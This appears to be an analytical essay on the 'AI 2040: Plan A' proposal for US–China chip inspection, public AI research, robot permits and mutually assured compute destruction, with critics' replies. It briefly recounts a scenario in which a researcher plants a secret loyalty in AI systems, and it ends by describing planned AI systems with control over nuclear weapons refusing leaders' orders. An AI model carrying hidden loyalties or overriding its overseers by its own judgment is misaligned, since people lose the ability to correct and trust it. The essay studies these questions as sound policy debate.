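Robots and drones that run their AI on board don't need a data center to keep moving. They need to recharge, but they can use any socket. If a police robot uses 500 watts on average, a force of 100,000 needs 50 megawatts, spread across every town in the country. Opponents could cut off this power only by blacking out the towns too, and the police would probably have generators before hospitals ran out of fuel for theirs.

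## AI 2040: Plan A

Controls on chips, robots and data centers would work better if governments coordinated them. The most detailed proposal for doing so is *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, released in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario with more than a dozen technical supplements. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They open almost all AI research to the public, put nearly all advanced chips under joint inspection and delay superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) from 2030 to 2040.

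The six authors call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American leaders choose wisely throughout, while everyone else behaves as the authors would expect. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

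### Public algorithms and closed weights

Plan A is open about research, but it keeps the weights of the best models locked in data centers. The supplement *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that leaked weights would greatly speed up secret AI projects and make misuse easier. It says neither would necessarily be fatal, but that protecting weights will probably become necessary once AI is as capable as top human experts. It also argues that terrorists might remove the safeguards from a very capable open model and use it to design biological weapons.

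"AI 2040: Plan A" therefore doesn't treat hardware control as a substitute for control of weights, at least for the most capable models. It relies on hardware control mainly to make public algorithms safer. Someone who has only the algorithms must still train a model, and training a leading one takes a large data center that inspectors can find. By contrast, someone who has the weights of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro needs just two servers to run it.

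This arrangement does not cover models that people have already downloaded. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader warned that newly published techniques might make existing open models dangerously capable. The plan therefore depends on regulators slowing the discovery of such techniques.

### Finding the chips

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the deal would start. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, contributed some of the scenario's text. Both governments would first locate all existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. According to the post, this would find an estimated 98.5 percent of the chips. Owners would then move their chips to licensed sites, where the other country's auditors could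 check what the chips were being used for. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

The missing 1.5 percent would be 150,000 of every 10 million chips, nearly enough to run the million AI officials in the earlier estimate. A secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, according to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. *Plan A* gives such a project about a 10 percent chance of building AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. Those odds are for a government trying to overtake the rest of the world. A few plotters looking for flaws in an army's robots might need only 160 chips, so an inspection that misses 1.5 percent would hardly hinder them.

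The two governments control new chips by telling the few companies that design or make them to sell only to licensed customers, and by putting inspectors in the factories. Plan A begins with the two largest holders of chips inspecting each other, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the recognized nuclear powers open few of their own facilities to inspection.

### Total research transparency

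After a pause of about six months in 2029, companies may train new models again, but only in research data centers that the public can observe. Other data centers run finished, approved models for customers. The companies still own both kinds. American and Chinese auditors make sure that each company logs its activities, and the public can read almost everything in the logs, including code and the reasoning that AI systems write down as they work. The weights and some of the training data go into a sealed database that no human can read. Anyone can buy computing time in a research data center and run experiments on unfinished models.

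To stop weights from leaking, each research center limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, and a public database keeps a copy of everything sent. Alexander writes that smuggling out a model's weights over the network would take decades. That must assume enormous models, or thieves who get only a sliver of the connection. At full speed, the 1.5 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take

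1,500,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second ≈ 17 days

and a model would have to be about 400 times larger to take 20 years.

*AI 2040: Plan A* accepts that secret projects will learn from the public research. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates, very roughly, that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 percent if governments published only edited reports, and 14 percent if researchers had to live inside a sealed site. *Plan A* still chooses total transparency because it treats bad regulation as a bigger worry than secret projects. When only a company's own staff understand its latest model, officials have to take advice from people with a stake in the answer.

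Publication should also give companies less reason to race, since a firm gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy immediately. Readers objected that companies still benefit from being first. One of them reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, had conceded in a podcast interview that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

Another reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion doubted that regulators could manage it. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data, which academics slowly come to suspect hides a real improvement. By the time American officials raise the matter, European and American companies have copied the method. He trusted governments much more to control chips, fabs and EUV machines, because these are physical objects. He proposed destroying them, which he thought would set AI back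 by 10 to 20 years if the deal later failed.

The authors' side replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips matters little when everyone else has billions, but it would matter a great deal if nobody else had any. Under any cap on hardware, a lower legal limit gives the owner of an illegal stockpile more power.

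### Permits for chips and robots

Plan A caps the amount of hardware but lets it grow enormously. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favorable review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rules. Countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that all parties can monitor, and let robots and compute grow by at most a factor of four each year. Companies trade permits for their share. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents of compute, about 4,300 times the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Demand is so high that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

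The proceeds pay for a *citizen's dividend*, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. If the American government sold permits for all 80 million robots at that price, it would raise

80,000,000 × $200,000 = $16 trillion

or about $47,000 for each of 340 million Americans. This is close to the $45,000 that the LessWrong review gives for the dividend in 2032. Alexander gives a lower starting figure, $25,000 in 2033, but has it rising to $1.6 million by 2035 as compute grows.

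People would need the dividend, because only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario. They would also lose the power that German workers had in 1920, since a general strike achieves little when hardly anyone works. The dividend would not restore that power, and a government that controls the payments could threaten to stop them. Citizens would be safer if the law made the payments automatic and the courts could enforce it.

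The robot cap may be the hardest part to negotiate. The LessWrong review points out that an equal limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States in robots, while Washington would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main deal and adding them a year or two later.

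Even a strictly enforced robot cap would do little to prevent a seizure of power at home. One police robot for every 500 people in the United States would come to 680,000 robots, less than 1 percent of the 80 million the country is permitted. The cap is meant to keep either country from outgrowing the other and to slow the rebuilding of chip factories after a breakdown. To protect citizens, a government would need separate limits on armed robots and on how many of them one person can command.

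### Mutually assured compute destruction

A treaty that lets both sides build billions of chips needs some way to stop a country that breaks it. "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. Each power puts its new data centers in a third country where its rival could easily seize them. China's go to Canada and America's to Mongolia. The hosts receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed.

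Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government. These messages work like the expiring licenses proposed for chips, with the rival holding the keys. Factories and robots also sit in zones that the rival could destroy.

The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain dominance through AI, and that fear of sabotage should deter everyone from trying. Mowshowitz calls compute destruction a version of MAIM, but the two differ greatly in practice.

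| | MAIM | Mutually assured compute destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Threats that each state makes for itself | A treaty |
| How a rival learns of a violation | Mainly spying | Auditors and monitoring devices on site |
| Location of data centers | The owner's choice, preferably away from cities | Third countries within the rival's reach |
| Means of stopping them | Covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then possibly missiles | Withholding "continue" messages, then seizure or destruction |

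States could adopt MAIM immediately because it needs no agreement. In September 2026 a former Obama administration official said it was time to consider military strikes on Chinese data centers (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). But a state that relies on spies may attack over a misunderstanding or miss a project altogether. Plan A gives both sides much better information and a way to turn chips off without military strikes. In return, each side has to let its rival shut down its most valuable industry, and neither legislature seems likely to agree to that before a severe crisis.

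### Davidson's objection and the authors' reply

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, thinks Plan A could make a breakdown much more dangerous. He worries about an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then speed up the research further. The plan holds back software from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. In his essay for Forethought, he compares the accumulated hardware to dry tinder stacked inside a city to help its people study an approaching fire.

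Davidson estimates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of *C*, the explosion is faster by a factor of

5^(log₁₀ *C*)

which is 25 in 2033 and 625 in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about 15 days in 2033, or 14 hours in 2040. These times are probably too short, because some experiments take a fixed number of days however many chips are available. A breakdown would still leave governments much less time to react than they would have had without the deal.

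Unused algorithms add to the danger. Researchers would keep publishing methods that regulators then banned as too risky, so a country that broke the deal could use them all at once. A country that feared a rival was about to do this would have a reason to break the deal first.

Davidson raised this problem with the AI Futures Project when commenting on a draft. The project's main reply is compute destruction, since a country that expects to lose its data centers has less reason to cheat. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that the build-out makes sense only if secret projects are a serious concern, monitoring is reliable and the destruction would happen.

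Davidson doubts that a violation would lead to this destruction. Auditors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the cheater could have copied its new model elsewhere and sent troops to defend its sites. His greatest doubt is whether the other side would choose to destroy anything. For example, if the United States cheated and both countries lost their exposed data centers, only chips in storage would be left. China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as many chips. It would also have to destroy American factories and robots and lose its own in return, so it might prefer to race to catch up.

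This is a strong objection, since governments also failed to act in time on the inspectors' findings in North Korea. As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheater's data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but nobody could refuse to act on a false alarm, and a hacker who faked a violation could destroy much of the world economy.

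He leans toward starting the other way round, with a ban on new chip factories and data centers while software improves slowly. Governments could add hardware later if that turned out to be safer, but would find it very hard to destroy billions of existing chips. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that smaller, more efficient models may reason in ways people can't read.

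The LessWrong reviewer answers Davidson differently, arguing that the danger depends more on how well people understand AI systems when the explosion begins than on its speed, and that each year of delay improves that understanding. Both could be right, in which case the deal becomes safer as understanding grows and more dangerous as chips accumulate, and nobody knows which effect is larger. According to Friedman, "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates a 48 percent chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6 percent annually, so planning for failure matters nearly as much as the deal itself.

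### Two governments with a veto

By ownership, Plan A would spread compute widely. Davidson gives the planned shares for 2040 as 35 percent for the United States, 20 percent for China and 45 percent for everyone else. If the others were all small holders, the concentration index by country would be about

35² + 20² = 1,625

compared with nearly 5,300 for the chips sold since 2022. Even if the others acted as one bloc, it would be only 3,650.

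However, owning chips matters less when someone else can turn them off. The United States and China negotiate the rules, and Alexander describes the other countries as observers who more or less lack a vote. These countries accept the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. India or Brazil, for example, might own plenty of chips and still need American and Chinese permission to use them.

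Adding a third power with its own veto would be complicated. Davidson notes that if Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centers within American reach and some within China's. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy those within China's reach, and China and Europe together could start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sees some protection in the fact that a shutdown would affect everyone. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he says Plan A would let any one of two to five actors cause a worldwide "compute winter", but that this is better than letting them cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. A government will not lightly stop its rival's chips if it must give up its own. This protection depends on how the "continue" messages work, and would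 be weaker if a government could withhold them from one company or city at a time.

Critics also fear that limits on data centers would eventually reach ordinary computers. Alexander concedes that university-grade hardware may become enough to train a dangerous model, and that preventing this entirely might take measures that seem authoritarian. "AI 2040: Plan A" aims to finish the work within a decade or two, before the question arises. Publishing algorithms leaves less time, because anyone can use an efficient method on their own computer. If algorithms improve faster than planned, governments will have to choose between searching homes and offices for hardware and giving up the control the deal depends on.

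The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the plan's restrictions already violate the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and against searches. Mowshowitz replies that free countries impose many worse restrictions for weaker reasons, and that critics who reject these should propose a better plan. Much of this disagreement depends on whether superintelligence is likely soon. Someone who thinks it isn't would see Plan A as creating a powerful inspection system for little benefit.

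### Power inside each country

Plan A is meant to prevent both domestic and international concentration of power. The AI Futures Project warns that without a deal, a tiny group or even one person could control the world's only army of superintelligent AI systems for some months. Under Plan A, dozens of companies in several countries have models of similar strength. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* lists preventing abuse by corporations and governments as the second most important reason for publishing research.

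Publication would make some of Forethought's scenarios much harder to carry out. In one, Dr. Nathan Reeves was able to build a secret loyalty into every later system because few people saw his project's work. If thousands of outsiders were reading the code and testing unfinished models, someone would have a good chance of noticing the loyalty. According to the supplement, judges would also supervise AI companies better if they could see the evidence.

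Seeing an abuse doesn't give anyone the means to stop it, though. A president who openly removes the checks on his power, one by one, has little to hide. His government would license the country's data centers, set its robot permits and pay its citizens, so he could reward loyal companies and punish the others. Companies would own their chips but need his approval to use them. China could withhold its "continue" messages from an American usurper, but it would have little reason to defend American elections.

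A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that the companies would stay private. If leaders believed superintelligence was coming and was as dangerous as "AI 2040: Plan A" says, he argued, they would take over the companies, and American law already gives them ways to do it. That would replace dozens of independent developers with one in each country. The plan would protect better against this if control of licenses and permits were shared with people the head of government can't dismiss.

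Around 2040, once researchers are confident that AI systems have the right goals, Plan A gives them final control over things like nuclear weapons. Elected leaders continue to make policy, but the AI refuses to help if one of them attempts a coup. Alexander expects each country to choose the values of its own systems or leave the choice to companies and individuals. If a country's ruler had removed the checks on his power by then, he would make that choice.
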